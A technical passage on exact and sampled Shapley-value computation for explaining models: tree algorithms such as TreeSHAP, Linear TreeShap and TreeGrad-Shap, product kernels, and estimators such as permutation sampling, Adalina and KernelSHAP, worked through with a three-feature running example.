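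Additive models replace each linear term wᵢxᵢ with a function gᵢ(xᵢ), which can be nonlinear. The Shapley value is then gᵢ(xᵢ) minus the average of gᵢ over the background sample. This average usually differs from the value of gᵢ at the feature's mean. For example, if a feature is 0 or 2 equally often and gᵢ squares it, the average of gᵢ is 2, but its value at the mean is 1.

A logistic regression is linear in its log-odds, so the closed form for linear models gives exact Shapley values for the log-odds. These values don't correspond to fixed changes in probability. Adding 1 to the log-odds raises a probability of 50% to about 73%, but raises one of 95% only to about 98%.

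### Removing features from a tree

The running example is not additive, because having both a and c adds 20 points, but it can be written as the sum of two trees. The first tree splits on a. It returns 20 if a is absent. If a is present, it splits on c and returns 50 without c or 70 with it. The second tree splits on b and returns 0 or 10.

With a single reference input, we can treat each leaf as a small game of its own. Let A be the features on its path where only the explained input passes the tests, and B the features where only the reference passes. The tree reaches the leaf exactly when a coalition includes all of A and none of B. (If both inputs fail on some feature, no coalition reaches the leaf.) For a leaf with value V, counting the orders in which a feature makes the difference gives

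$$V\,\frac{(|A|-1)!\,|B|!}{(|A|+|B|)!}\ \text{ for each feature in } A,\qquad -V\,\frac{|A|!\,(|B|-1)!}{(|A|+|B|)!}\ \text{ for each feature in } B$$

Explaining (1,1,1) against (0,0,0) then takes five leaves:

| Leaf | A | B | Credit to a | Credit to b | Credit to c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | none | a | −20 | 0 | 0 |
| 50 | a | c | 25 | 0 | −25 |
| 70 | a, c | none | 35 | 0 | 35 |
| 0 | none | b | 0 | 0 | 0 |
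| 10 | b | none | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| **Total** | | | **40** | **10** | **10** |

These values equal those computed from the full table of coalitions. Let L be the number of leaves in the tree and D its depth, the largest number of tests on any path. Each leaf takes about D steps, so a tree takes about L × D steps for one reference input and m × L × D for a background sample of m inputs.

TreeSHAP, which Lundberg and colleagues developed for trees, can avoid the factor m. When a node splits on a removed feature, the algorithm follows both branches and averages the results, weighting each branch by the share of training cases that took it. This method, called path-dependent removal, needs no background sample because the tree stores the shares.

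Suppose that the training cases split evenly at every test in the example. The first tree's value is then 40 for the empty coalition, 60 for a alone, 45 for c alone and 70 for both, which gives Shapley values of 22.5 for a and 7.5 for c. The second tree gives b a value of 5. The three values sum to 35, the difference between the starting level of 45 and the score of 80. They differ from the earlier values of 40, 10 and 10 because the baseline is now an average case instead of (0,0,0).

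Lundberg and colleagues presented path-dependent removal as a way to compute the conditional expectation. Van den Broeck and colleagues use a data set of six cases to show that it computes a different quantity. Two of the cases have neither of two features, one has only the first, one has only the second and two have both. They also conclude that TreeSHAP cannot be corrected to compute exact conditional values in polynomial time unless #P-hard problems can also be solved in polynomial time.

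We can compare the three rules on those six cases, using a model that returns 1 when both features are present. The features play identical roles in the model and in the data. For a case with both features, the marginal and conditional rules assign 1/3 to each, but path-dependent removal assigns 5/12 to the feature the tree tests first and 1/4 to the other. When only the first-tested feature is kept, the branch shares below it come from cases that have that feature, as the conditional rule requires. When only the second is kept, the shares at the top of the tree don't depend on it, as under the marginal rule. Two trees that make identical predictions can therefore produce different explanations.

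There is good reason to prefer a background sample when the explanation should depend only on the model's predictions and the chosen data. Path-dependent values take less computation, and the fastest tree algorithms compute them.

### What TreeSHAP tracks down each path

Under path-dependent removal, a leaf's contribution with all features removed is its value multiplied by the share of training cases that reach it. Keeping feature j multiplies this contribution by a factor q_j. The factor is 0 if the explained input fails any test on that feature along the path to the leaf. Otherwise, it is 1 divided by the product of the branch shares at those tests.

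A quarter of the cases reach the leaf with value 70, so its base amount is 17.5. Its factors for a and c are both 2, so it contributes 17.5 to the empty coalition, 35 to each coalition of one and 70 to the full coalition.

As TreeSHAP moves down the path, it keeps a running total for each coalition size, here 17.5, 70 and 70 before the Shapley weights are applied. Each new feature changes all the totals, which takes up to D steps. At the leaf, TreeSHAP calculates each feature's contribution separately by removing the feature from the totals, which again takes up to D steps, and working out how much difference it makes to what remains. With up to D features on a path, this takes up to D² steps per leaf and L × D² for the tree.

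### How Linear TreeShap saves a factor of D

Yu, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Linear TreeShap*, store the same totals as the coefficients of a polynomial. For a leaf with base amount R, it is

$$G(y)=R\prod_{j}(q_j+y)$$

with one factor for each feature on the path. When we multiply out the brackets, each feature supplies q_j if it is kept and y if it is removed. The coefficient of yᵏ is thus the leaf's total contribution to all coalitions with k features removed. The first tree has three of these polynomials:

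| Leaf | Base amount | Factor for a | Factor for c | Polynomial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 10 | 0 | not tested | 10y |
| 50 | 12.5 | 2 | 0 | 12.5y² + 25y |
| 70 | 17.5 | 2 | 2 | 17.5y² + 70y + 70 |

A feature's credit comes from dividing the polynomial by that feature's factor (q + y), dividing each coefficient of the result by the number of coalitions it covers, averaging over the coalition sizes, and multiplying by q − 1. For feature a at the leaf with value 70, the first division leaves 17.5y + 35. Each coefficient covers one coalition, so the average is (17.5 + 35)/2 = 26.25. Since q − 1 is 1, the credit is also 26.25.

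Doing this for every feature at every leaf would be as slow as TreeSHAP, so the algorithm saves time by adding polynomials before dividing them. This works because all the leaves below the "yes" branch for feature a have the same factor for a, as long as no later test uses a again. The algorithm adds the polynomials of leaves 50 and 70 to get 30y² + 95y + 70 and divides by (2 + y) once, leaving 30y + 35. The coefficients average 32.5, which is a's credit from both leaves. The "no" branch contributes −10, so a receives 22.5. Feature c gets 26.25 from its "yes" branch and −18.75 from its "no" branch, or 7.5 in all.

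Paths of different lengths have polynomials of different degrees, which we cannot add directly and then average correctly. The algorithm first multiplies the shorter one by (1 + y). This is the factor of a feature with q = 1, a null player, so it leaves every credit unchanged. Leaf 20's polynomial becomes 10y² + 10y, and the sum at the top of the tree is

$$40y^2+105y+70$$

The coefficients are the value of the empty coalition, the sum of the values of a alone and c alone (60 + 45), and the value of a and c together. If a path tests the same feature again, the algorithm replaces the old factor with a new one and subtracts the credit the earlier branch assigned to those leaves.

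Multiplying and dividing polynomials in the usual form would add a logarithmic factor to the running time. Yu and colleagues avoid this by storing each polynomial as its values at D + 1 fixed points, so that adding, multiplying or dividing takes one operation per point. A preparatory calculation of about D³ steps, which depends only on the depth, lets us obtain the credits from these values.

Linear TreeShap takes about D steps at each node of a tree of depth D. A tree with L leaves has 2L − 1 nodes, so the time to explain one input is linear in L × D. At a fixed depth, the time grows in proportion to the size of the tree. In a very lopsided tree, D can be almost as large as L, and the time then grows with L². Features that the tree never tests don't add to the time.

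| Method | Removal | Time per tree and explained input | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaf by leaf | Background sample of m | m × L × D | L |
| TreeSHAP | Path-dependent | L × D² | D² + n |
| Fast TreeSHAP, version 2 | Path-dependent | L × D, after preparation of L × 2ᴰ × D | L × 2ᴰ |
| Linear TreeShap | Path-dependent | L × D | D² + n |

For a full tree of depth 10, with 1,024 leaves, the formulas give about 102,000 steps for TreeSHAP and 10,000 for Linear TreeShap. The leaf-by-leaf method takes about a million steps with 100 reference inputs. These counts omit constant factors and are for a single tree, so the total for an ensemble is the count times the number of trees.

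Yu and colleagues timed the path-dependent methods on two data sets with 64 and 81 features, using one processor core and trees of depth 2 to 18. Linear TreeShap was the fastest in every setting. Its advantage over TreeSHAP was greater for deep trees on the 81-feature data set, because the degree of its polynomials depends on how many different features a path tests. At depth 18, the second version of Fast TreeSHAP needs a table with on the order of 262,000 entries per leaf. On the 81-feature data set, this took so much memory that the method switched to its first version, which takes L × D² steps like TreeSHAP.

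### Rounding errors in deep trees

Linear TreeShap is mathematically exact, but Li, Yu and Low (2026), in *TreeGrad-Ranker*, found that its rounding errors can become enormous in deep trees. The errors arise when the algorithm computes credits from a polynomial's values at fixed points, which requires inverting a matrix. The matrix's condition number, which measures how much it can magnify small relative errors, grows exponentially with depth D and exceeds 100,000 by depth 20.

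TreeGrad-Shap's developers measured errors in Linear TreeShap up to 10¹⁵ times as large as those of their own algorithm. Double-precision arithmetic carries about 16 significant digits. If TreeGrad-Shap's errors are close to that limit, the worst results from Linear TreeShap have almost no correct digits. The errors should be much smaller for shallow trees, which are common in boosted ensembles.

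One remedy is to use complex numbers spaced evenly around a circle as the fixed points. The condition number is then 1 at any depth. Li and colleagues use this in the TreeProb algorithm, and note that Jiang and colleagues found the same solution to a related problem in 2025. But some intermediate numbers become too small for the computer to represent, and the error still grows quickly once there are many points.

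TreeGrad-Shap avoids the matrix altogether. Suppose that every other feature joins the coalition independently with probability t. Work out the expected marginal contribution of feature i, then average it over all t from 0 to 1. The result is the Shapley value:

$$\phi_i=\int_0^1 \mathbb{E}_t\left[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\right]dt$$

In the first tree, a adds 20 without c and 25 with c. Its expected contribution is 20 + 5t, which averages 22.5 over t. The expected contribution of c is 5 + 5t, which averages 7.5.

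For a tree of depth D, the expected contribution is a polynomial in t of degree less than D. Gauss–Legendre quadrature, a standard method of numerical integration, computes its average exactly from about D/2 well-chosen values of t. In the example, one value is enough, because at t = 1/2 the two expressions already equal 22.5 and 7.5. Each value of t takes a single pass over the tree, about L steps, so the total is again about L × D steps, and memory use is proportional to L. The method combines the results of the passes using positive weights that add up to 1, so this step does not magnify rounding errors.

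For deep trees, TreeGrad-Shap is a better choice than Linear TreeShap because its running time grows at the same rate and it avoids Linear TreeShap's instability. But it still uses path-dependent removal, so its values, though more precise, still depend on the order of the tests.

### Product kernels

The same algebra works for some non-tree models. Kernel methods, such as support vector machines and kernel ridge regression, compare an input with the training cases and add up weighted similarities. In a product kernel, the similarity is a product with one factor per feature. For the popular Gaussian kernel, the factor for feature j is exp(−γ(xⱼ − zⱼ)²), which is 1 when the input x and the training case z have the same value for that feature and approaches 0 as the values move apart.

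*Amortized Linear-time Exact Shapley Value for Product-Kernel Methods* (2025) removes a feature by setting its factor to 1. The value function is then

$$v(S)=\sum_r \alpha_r\prod_{j\in S}k_j(x_j,z_{rj})$$

where r runs over the training cases and αᵣ is the weight of each. Every term is a product over the kept features, just like the contribution of a leaf. The algorithm computes all n Shapley values in time quadratic in n. The "linear time" in the title is the average per feature, which is yet another meaning of the phrase.

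This removal rule needs no background sample, but a factor of 1 means that the input matches every training case on the removed feature, which is impossible for a real input if the training cases differ there. The values are exact for this game and will generally differ from marginal Shapley values for the same model.

*QuadraSHAP* (2026) computes values for the same game by numerical integration. Its results are approximate, with a certified error that the user can choose. Five or six evaluation points were enough for an error of 10⁻⁶. On synthetic data with 50 features, it took 2 milliseconds per explanation on an ordinary processor, compared with 0.17 seconds for the exact quadratic-time method. The exact method took 79.4 seconds with 1,000 features and did not finish within the 300-second limit with 2,000. *QuadraSHAP* took 0.3 seconds with 5,000 features. On 100 texts, it took 1.5 to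 24 seconds each, while the exact method finished none within the limit.

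## Estimating with random orderings and random subsets

Exact algorithms depend on a model's structure, so they don't help with a model we can only run, or with one whose exact Shapley values are intractable. For these models we estimate the values from a limited number of queries. The estimators below work with any value function. They differ in which coalitions they query and in how many features' estimates each query improves.

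### Sampling whole orders

Permutation sampling applies the Shapley formula over feature orderings to a random sample of orderings. For each sampled ordering, it adds the features one at a time and evaluates the value function after each addition. It then averages each feature's contributions across the sample.

One ordering passes through n + 1 coalitions. The empty and full coalitions are the same every time, so each ordering after the first takes n − 1 new model runs and gives one marginal contribution for every feature. Going through whole orderings therefore takes about half as many runs as Štrumbelj and Kononenko's method, which needs two for each contribution.

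The estimate is unbiased, meaning its average over all possible random draws equals the true value. This follows from the formula because the algorithm draws each order with equal probability. The estimates also add up to the right total, v(N) − v(∅), after any number of orders, because the changes along each order sum to that total.

The number of queries grows in proportion to n if we limit each feature's error separately, but to about n² if we limit the combined error, usually measured as the square root of the sum of the squared errors. If each of the n features has an error of 0.01, the combined error is 0.01√n. Keeping the combined error at ε therefore requires individual errors of about ε/√n. Reducing an error by a factor of √n takes n times as many orderings, and each ordering takes about n queries, so the total is about n² queries.

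Some games are this difficult. Suppose a coalition is worth 1 if it has an even number of features and −1 if it has an odd number. Each arrival then changes the value by 2, so the squared contributions along one order sum to 4n. With an even number of features, all the Shapley values are 0, so the expected squared error after one order is also 4n. Reducing it to ε² takes 4n/ε² orders, or about 4n²/ε² queries.

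Few models come close to that. If adding a feature never lowers the value and all values lie between 0 and 1, the contributions along an order are never negative and add up to at most 1. Their squares therefore also add up to at most 1, however many features there are. The number of orders no longer has to grow with n, so the number of queries grows only in proportion to n.

### An order and its reverse

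In the running example, where the score is 20 + 30a + 10b + 20ac, the order a, b, c gives contributions of 30, 10 and 20. The reverse order gives 50 to a, 10 to b and nothing to c. The averages are 40, 10 and 10, which are exactly the Shapley values.

This happens because an interaction's full amount enters the score when the last of its features is added, so each order credits all of it to that feature. Reversing the order swaps which of a and c comes last, so each gets the 20 points in one order and nothing in the other. The average is the equal split that the Shapley value requires. If every interaction in a model involves at most two features, one order and its reverse give exact values in 2n queries, or 60 queries for a model with 30 features.

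One order and its reverse are not enough to give exact values when three features interact. If we add a term 30abc to the score, each feature should receive 10 more points. But the order a, b, c credits all 30 to c and the reverse credits all 30 to a, so b gets nothing. The estimate then needs more pairs of orders, with other features in the middle. We rarely know in advance whether a model has such interactions, but we can check by comparing two pairs. If their values differ and the value function has no random noise, at least one interaction involves three or more features. If they agree, the model may still have such interactions that these orders missed.

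Reversing an order gives the complements of its coalitions. For example, the order a, b, c gives {a} and {a, b}, and its reverse gives {c} and {b, c}. Using an order together with its reverse is therefore a form of paired sampling, which evaluates each sampled coalition along with its complement.

### Stratified sampling

A random set of orders may also give too much influence to unusual contributions at one coalition size. Stratified sampling estimates the average contribution at each size separately and then takes the mean across sizes, since the Shapley formula gives every size the same total weight. Feature c adds 0 to the empty coalition, 10 on average to a coalition of one, and 20 to the coalition of two, so the mean is 10. Only the average for coalitions of one can contain sampling error, because the other two sizes have just one coalition each.

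An algorithm can then use more queries on the sizes where contributions vary most. But it needs memory proportional to n² to store an average for every feature at every size. *Adalina* also points out that adjusting the sampling this way makes the samples depend on one another, and that existing methods of this kind have not been proven to have clearly lower error.

### How one query can serve every feature

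The estimators so far turn coalition values into differences before averaging them. We can instead average the values first. For feature i, let Aₛ be the average value of the coalitions of size s that contain i, and Bₛ the average value of those that don't. Then

$$\phi_i=\frac{1}{n}\left(\sum_{s=1}^{n}A_s-\sum_{s=0}^{n-1}B_s\right)$$

This works because every coalition of size s that contains i consists of i and one coalition of size s − 1 without it, so the average contribution of i at that size is Aₛ − Bₛ₋₁. For feature a in the running example, the averages with a are 50, 65 and 80, and those without it are 20, 25 and 30. Their means are 65 and 25, a difference of 40.

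The value of any coalition other than the empty and full ones belongs in the A average of each feature inside it and the B average of each feature outside it, so a single query can update all n estimates.

Li, Yu and Low build the estimator in *Adalina* on this idea. It has three steps:

1. Draw a size s between 1 and n − 1, with probability qₛ.
2. Draw a coalition S uniformly from those of that size, and query v(S).
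3. Multiply v(S) by a vector of weights, z, and add the result to a running total.

The weights are

$$z_i=\frac{1}{s\,q_s}\ \text{ if } i\in S,\qquad z_i=-\frac{1}{(n-s)\,q_s}\ \text{ if } i\notin S$$

After T draws, the algorithm divides the total by T and adds an equal share of v(N) − v(∅) to each feature's estimate, which accounts for the two coalitions it never draws.

The estimate is unbiased. A random coalition of size s contains feature i with probability s/n, so the coalitions of size s that contain i contribute qₛ × (s/n) × Aₛ/(s qₛ) = Aₛ/n in expectation, as the formula requires. The same cancellation gives −Bₛ/n for the coalitions of size s without i.

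With three features, each of the two sizes has probability 1/2, so all six coalitions are equally likely:

| Coalition | Value | Weights for a, b, c | Value times weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 50 | 2, −1, −1 | 100, −50, −50 |
| b | 30 | −1, 2, −1 | −30, 60, −30 |
| c | 20 | −1, −1, 2 | −20, −20, 40 |
| a, b | 60 | 1, 1, −2 | 60, 60, −120 |
| a, c | 70 | 1, −2, 1 | 70, −140, 70 |
| b, c | 30 | −2, 1, 1 | −60, 30, 30 |
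| **Mean** | | | **20, −10, −10** |

The equal share is 60/3 = 20 points. Adding it to each mean gives 40, 10 and 10. The weights in each row sum to zero, so the estimates always add up to 60. Estimates from a single draw can still be far off. For example, drawing only {a} gives 120, −30 and −30.

### Which sizes to draw

The estimate is unbiased for any choice of probabilities, as long as every size has some chance of being drawn, but its error depends on that choice. For a coalition of size s, the squared length of the weight vector is n/(qₛ² s(n − s)). If no coalition value is larger than C in absolute terms, the expected squared length of one update is at most

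$$C^2\,n\,D,\qquad D=\sum_{s=1}^{n-1}\frac{1}{q_s\,s\,(n-s)}$$

We want the probabilities that make D as small as possible. Raising qₛ slightly lowers its term at a rate of 1/(qₛ² s(n − s)). At the best choice this rate must be equal for all sizes, since otherwise we could reduce D by moving some probability to a size with a higher rate. Solving for qₛ gives

$$q_s\propto\frac{1}{\sqrt{s\,(n-s)}}$$

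With 100 features, this assigns about 3.5% of the draws to coalitions of one feature, about 3.5% to coalitions of 99, and only 0.7% to coalitions of 50. It also makes all the weight vectors equally long, so updates differ in length only because coalition values differ. The resulting D, which we can call D*, approaches π² (about 9.9) as features are added but never exceeds it.

Chen, Seshadri and colleagues (2025) had already proposed this distribution in *A Unified Framework for Provably Efficient Algorithms to Estimate Shapley Values*, as a compromise between two others. The first, normally used by KernelSHAP, Lundberg and Lee's regression method, is proportional to 1/(s(n − s)) and concentrates on very small and very large coalitions. The second, which Musco and Witter (2024) use in *Provably Accurate Shapley Value Estimation via Leverage Score Sampling*, gives every coalition size the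 same probability. The compromise is the geometric mean of the two. *Adalina* proves that this mean is the only distribution that minimises D.

For both of the other distributions, D grows only in proportion to log n. With 30 features, D is 7.7, compared with 6.8 for the best distribution. Even with 3,072 features, D is less than twice the best distribution's value, at 17.2 compared with 9.5.

### A bound on the whole error

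A concentration inequality limits the chance that an average of random quantities ends up far from its expected value. The version in *Adalina* treats each update as a single vector. Take M independent random vectors with mean zero, limited length and expected squared length of at most σ². For any ε that is not too large, the chance that their average is longer than ε satisfies

$$P\left(\left\|\frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M}X_j\right\|\ge\epsilon\right)\le 2\exp\left(-\frac{M\epsilon^2}{4\sigma^2}\right)$$

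The number of features affects this bound only through σ². For the estimator above, σ² is at most nD*C². Setting the right-hand side equal to δ, the permitted chance of failure, and solving for the number of draws gives

$$T=\frac{4\,n\,D^*C^2}{\epsilon^2}\log\frac{2}{\delta}$$

Since D* stays below 10, this is of order (n/ε²) log(1/δ), the query complexity that the first section quoted.

Earlier proofs gave weaker results for closely related estimators. One approach was to limit each feature's error to ε/√n and add up the n separate chances of failure, which replaces log(1/δ) with log(n/δ). Chen, Seshadri and colleagues obtained n/(ε²δ) for the averaging form of their estimator. The 1/δ factor matters most when we want a very small chance of failure. Applying Chebyshev's inequality to the same estimator gives a factor of 1/δ in place of 4 log(2/δ). These factors are 10 and 12 at δ = 10%,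 but 100 and 21 at δ = 1%.

The algorithm stores only n running totals, so its memory also grows in proportion to n. But each query updates n numbers, so with the number of queries proportional to n, the updates alone require on the order of n² steps.

### Other estimators of the same form

For any coalition size, the expected weight of each feature is zero, because its chance of being inside the coalition balances its chance of being outside. We can therefore subtract from v(S) any number that depends only on the coalition's size without biasing the estimate. Several published estimators differ only in what they subtract and how often they draw each size. In the table, λ is the equal share, (v(N) − v(∅))/n.

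| Estimator | Probability of size s | Subtracted from v(S) | Order of queries, times 1/ε² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unbiased KernelSHAP, original | ∝ 1/(s(n − s)) | nothing | n log n · log(1/δ) |
| Unbiased KernelSHAP, equal sizes | 1/(n − 1) | λs | n log n · log(1/δ) |
| Unbiased KernelSHAP, modified | ∝ 1/√(s(n − s)) | λs | n log(1/δ) |
| SHAP-IQ | ∝ 1/(s(n − s)) | v(∅) | n log n · log(1/δ) |
| One-for-all | ∝ 1/√(s(n − s)) | nothing | n log(n/δ) |
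| Adalina | ∝ 1/√(s(n − s)) | running mean of v(S) | n log(1/δ) |

KernelSHAP obtains Shapley values as the coefficients of a regression. Covert and Lee (2021), in *Improving KernelSHAP*, derived the unbiased version from the same regression. The regression's solution depends on how often features occur together in the sampled coalitions and on the coalitions' values. The sampling probabilities determine the first part, so we can calculate it exactly and estimate only the second. The solution then becomes an average over the sampled values, which makes it unbiased.

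Covert and Lee ran the original KernelSHAP and an unbiased version 250 times each on a prediction from a census income data set. Nearly all the error in both came from random variation between runs. The original varied much less and had almost no bias, so they recommend it over the unbiased version for practical use.

SHAP-IQ also estimates feature interactions. For single features, it subtracts the starting level from every value and uses KernelSHAP's usual probabilities for subset sizes, which are not optimal in the worst case.

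One-for-all sampling, which Li and Yu introduced in 2024, keeps a separate A and B average for each feature at each size. It needs memory proportional to n², but it can then combine the averages with any weights to estimate other semivalues, which average marginal contributions but don't have to satisfy the efficiency axiom. One example is the Banzhaf value, which gives every coalition the same weight. One-for-all divides each sum by the actual number of samples in it. Replacing these counts with their expected values produces the estimator with n running totals and makes the estimate unbiased. However, *Adalina* notes that biased estimators of this kind can be much more accurate in practice, for reasons that theory has not yet explained.

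### A game that favours other probabilities

The optimal probabilities minimise the error bound for the hardest game, so other probabilities may do better on a particular game. Chen, Seshadri and colleagues constructed a game to show this. A simpler game of the same kind has 100 features and is worth 1 when exactly one feature is missing and 0 otherwise. All its Shapley values are 0. If we subtract nothing from the coalition values, the mean squared error (the expected squared length of the list of errors) after T queries is 100/T with equal probabilities, 29/T with the modified distribution and 10/T with KernelSHAP's. KernelSHAP's distribution has the smallest error because it draws coalitions with one missing feature more often than the other two do.

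As n grows, the modified distribution does better than equal probabilities by a factor of about √n in their game, but worse than KernelSHAP's distribution by a factor of about √n/log n. *Adalina* instead describes the modified distribution as worse than equal probabilities by a factor of √n. It argues that this doesn't contradict the linear bound because the bound assumes that the values don't grow with n, and in that game they do.

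That explanation is unnecessary. The growth comes entirely from a term proportional to the coalition's size, which the estimators subtract anyway. Removing that term from the game keeps the values bounded and leaves the ratios between the errors unchanged. The errors don't contradict the bound, which only limits how large they can be. For the modified distribution in the game with 100 features, the bound is 812/T, far above the actual error of 29/T.

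Chen, Seshadri and colleagues also compared the distributions on eight tabular data sets. They trained boosted ensembles of 100 trees, so they could compute exact values for comparison, and repeated each estimate with 100 random seeds. The three distributions performed similarly, though equal probabilities were slightly more accurate than the modified distribution and had a larger advantage over KernelSHAP's. The test covered one prediction per data set, too few to establish a general ranking, but it suggests that the choice of sizes matters less than one might expect from the theory.

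The choice of what to subtract made more difference. The averaging estimators gave better results when they subtracted λs than when they subtracted nothing. Allowing repeated coalitions (sampling with replacement) made little difference to them.

### When pairing helps and when it hurts

Covert and Lee proposed paired sampling to speed up KernelSHAP. They proved that it improves the unbiased version under a certain condition on the game, and found similar gains for the original version. *Adalina* gives an exact criterion for when paired sampling helps in its family of estimators.

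A coalition and its complement have opposite weight vectors, provided that sizes s and n − s have the same probability. Together, they contribute

$$\frac{v(S)-v(N\setminus S)}{2}\,z_S$$

so anything that their two values have in common cancels out. Let φ′ be the list of Shapley values after subtracting the equal share from each. With the optimal size probabilities and the same total number of queries, pairing lowers the mean squared error exactly when

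$$n\,D^*\,\mathbb{E}\left[v(S)\,v(N\setminus S)\right]+\|\phi'\|^2>0$$

This always holds if the model outputs a probability, because the average product of non-negative values cannot be negative. It can fail for outputs that can be positive or negative, such as log-odds.

Pairing each coalition with its complement can at most double the mean squared error at the same budget. It does so for an additive model whose values we have shifted so that every coalition's complement has exactly the opposite value, because the second query in each pair then gives no new information. If each coalition instead has the same value as its complement, pairing removes the error entirely.

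*Adalina* tested the criterion on tree models, some with only positive values and others with values of both signs. The criterion correctly predicted whether pairing reduced or increased the error.

In the running example the average product is 1,600, so the left-hand side is 6 × 1,600 + 600 = 10,200. Pairing reduces the mean squared error from 12,600/T to 2,400/T. Unlike an order and its reverse, a random coalition and its complement don't give exact values here, even though no interaction involves more than two features.

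### Subtracting a running mean

The error of the basic estimator depends on the size of the coalition values, not just on the differences between them. Adding 1,000 points to every score would leave the Shapley values unchanged but make the estimates far less accurate. Subtracting a constant γ from every value reduces this problem. The mean squared error after T queries is then

$$\frac{n\,D^*\,\mathbb{E}\left[(v(S)-\gamma)^2\right]-\|\phi'\|^2}{T}$$

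which is smallest when γ is the mean value of the sampled coalitions. With the optimal probabilities, the average in this formula runs over the same distribution that the algorithm samples from. The queries that estimate the Shapley values can therefore also estimate the best constant, at no extra cost.

After each query, Adalina updates three running averages: the weighted values v(S)z, the weights z and the plain values v(S). At the end it computes

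$$\hat\phi=\overline{v\,z}-\bar v\,\bar z+\lambda$$

where the bars denote averages over the samples, and λ is added to every feature. The first two terms amount to a covariance between the coalition values and each feature's weight.

Suppose the sample contains only the coalitions {a} and {a, b}. The basic estimator averages their rows in the earlier table and adds 20, which gives 100 for a, 25 for b and −65 for c. Feature a belongs to both coalitions, so it gets credit for their full scores of 50 and 60, including the 20 points the model gives everyone. Adalina multiplies the average weights of 1.5, 0 and −1.5 by the mean score of 55 and subtracts the results from the basic estimates. This gives 17.5, 25 and 17.5, which are much closer overall to the true values of 40, 10 and 10.

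Using the same samples for the mean introduces a slight bias, which multiplies φ′ by 1 − 1/T on average. After 10,000 queries, this is a reduction of 0.01%. For the Shapley value, the mean squared error exceeds that of the best constant by at most a term of order 1/T². The proved bound on the number of queries is still of order (n/ε²) log(1/δ), but its constant is nine times as large as for the basic estimator. The larger constant comes from the method of proof and doesn't imply a larger actual error.

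Applying Adalina directly to paired samples gives the same result as pairing alone, because each pair already cancels any constant, including the mean that Adalina subtracts. Whether pairing beats subtracting the mean depends on the covariance between the values of a coalition and its complement, which replaces the average product in the criterion. In the running example, coalitions with high scores tend to have complements with low scores, so subtracting the mean works better.

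The next table gives the number of queries each method would need on that example to reach a mean squared error of 1, not counting the two for the empty and full coalitions. A game with only eight coalitions doesn't need sampling, but its exact errors are easy to calculate.

| Method | Queries for a mean squared error of 1 |
|---|---|
| Random subsets, nothing subtracted | 12,600 |
| Random subsets, starting level subtracted (SHAP-IQ) | 4,600 |
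| Random subsets in pairs | 2,400 |
| Random subsets, best constant subtracted | 1,333 |
| Random subsets, 20 + 20s subtracted | 1,000 |
| Random subsets, mean for each size subtracted | 733 |
| Random orders | 400 |
| An order and its reverse | exact after 4 |

Random orders do better in this game than every version of subset sampling, although their worst-case bound is n times as large. Permutation sampling uses differences between the values of successive coalitions, so the starting level cancels, and the differences vary little between orders here. Subset sampling's linear bound is a reason to trust it on an unfamiliar game, but doesn't show that it will be more accurate for a given model.

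### How Adalina performed

Li, Yu and Low tested Adalina on twelve data sets with 32 to 3,072 features. They trained an ensemble of ten boosted trees on each and used path-dependent removal, so that an exact tree algorithm could supply the true values. Most estimates used 1,000 queries per feature. The three largest data sets had smaller budgets:

| Data set | Features | Queries per feature | Total queries |
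|---|---|---|---|
| Nine smaller sets | 32 to 308 | 1,000 | 32,000 to 308,000 |
| Smartphone activity | 561 | 100 | 56,100 |
| Fashion-MNIST (images of clothing) | 784 | 100 | 78,400 |
| Small CIFAR-10 (colour photographs) | 3,072 | 20 | 61,440 |

They compared Adalina with other estimators whose memory use grows in proportion to n, averaging the results over ten random seeds. Adalina performed consistently well on semivalues other than the Shapley value, such as weighted Banzhaf values. For the Shapley value itself, unbiased KernelSHAP was sometimes much more accurate.

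Both methods used the same size probabilities in this comparison, so the difference comes from what they subtract. Unbiased KernelSHAP subtracts λs, which rises with coalition size, while Adalina subtracts the same constant at every size. A model's expected output often moves steadily from the starting level towards the full output as features are added, and a constant does not change with it. On this evidence, the modified version of unbiased KernelSHAP is the better choice for Shapley values. It has the same linear query bound as Adalina and needs no more memory.

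The comparison covered only tree ensembles and did not include permutation sampling or the original KernelSHAP regression. On their own data sets, Chen, Seshadri and colleagues found that regressions on the sampled coalitions tended to be more accurate than simple averages but took longer to compute. They also show that subtracting a good guess of the whole value function should reduce the error further. Unlike a function of size alone, such a guess can distinguish between coalitions of the same size, but we must be able to compute its Shapley values and add them back.

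## Estimating by regression and by fitting a simpler model

The simplest approximation of the value function assigns each feature a fixed number and predicts a coalition's value by adding up its members' numbers. If we choose these numbers by a particular weighted regression over all coalitions, they equal the Shapley values, no matter how far the value function is from additive.

### The least-squares problem

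Let xᵢ be the points for feature i. The regression minimises

$$\sum_{0<|S|<n} w_{|S|}\Big(v(S)-v(\varnothing)-\sum_{i\in S}x_i\Big)^2,\qquad w_s=\frac{1}{\binom{n}{s}\,s\,(n-s)}$$

The prediction must be exact for the empty coalition and for the full one. Starting it at v(∅) meets the first constraint, and the second requires the points to add up to v(N) − v(∅).

In the running example, where the score is 20 + 30a + 10b + 20ac, every weight is 1/6. The Shapley values of 40, 10 and 10 give these predictions:

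| Coalition | Value above the start | Prediction | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 30 | 40 | −10 |
| b | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| c | 0 | 10 | −10 |
| a, b | 40 | 50 | −10 |
| a, c | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| b, c | 10 | 20 | −10 |

The squared errors add up to 400. Moving 5 points from c to a raises the sum to 500, and no other division of the 60 points brings it below 400.

To see why, suppose we move a little credit from feature j to feature i. The prediction changes only for coalitions that contain exactly one of the two, so we can pair each T ∪ {i} with T ∪ {j}. At the minimum, the weighted errors must have the same sum over the coalitions with i as over those with j. This makes xᵢ − xⱼ a weighted average of v(T ∪ {i}) − v(T ∪ {j}) over all T that contain neither feature. The weights w give every size of T the same total weight in this average, and subtracting the Shapley formula for j from the one for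 i gives the same average. The xᵢ and the Shapley values therefore have the same differences and the same total, so they are equal.

Comparing a with c gives 50 − 20 = 30 without b and 60 − 30 = 30 with b. Both results equal the difference between 40 and 10. Comparing b with c gives 10 and −10, which average to 0.

### KernelSHAP

The full regression needs all 2ⁿ coalition values. KernelSHAP solves it on a sample:

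1. Query the empty and full coalitions to set the two constraints.
2. Draw other coalitions with probability proportional to w, and query them.
3. Find the points that minimise the squared error on the sample while adding up to the right total.

The drawing probabilities already contain the weights, so each drawn coalition counts equally in step 3.

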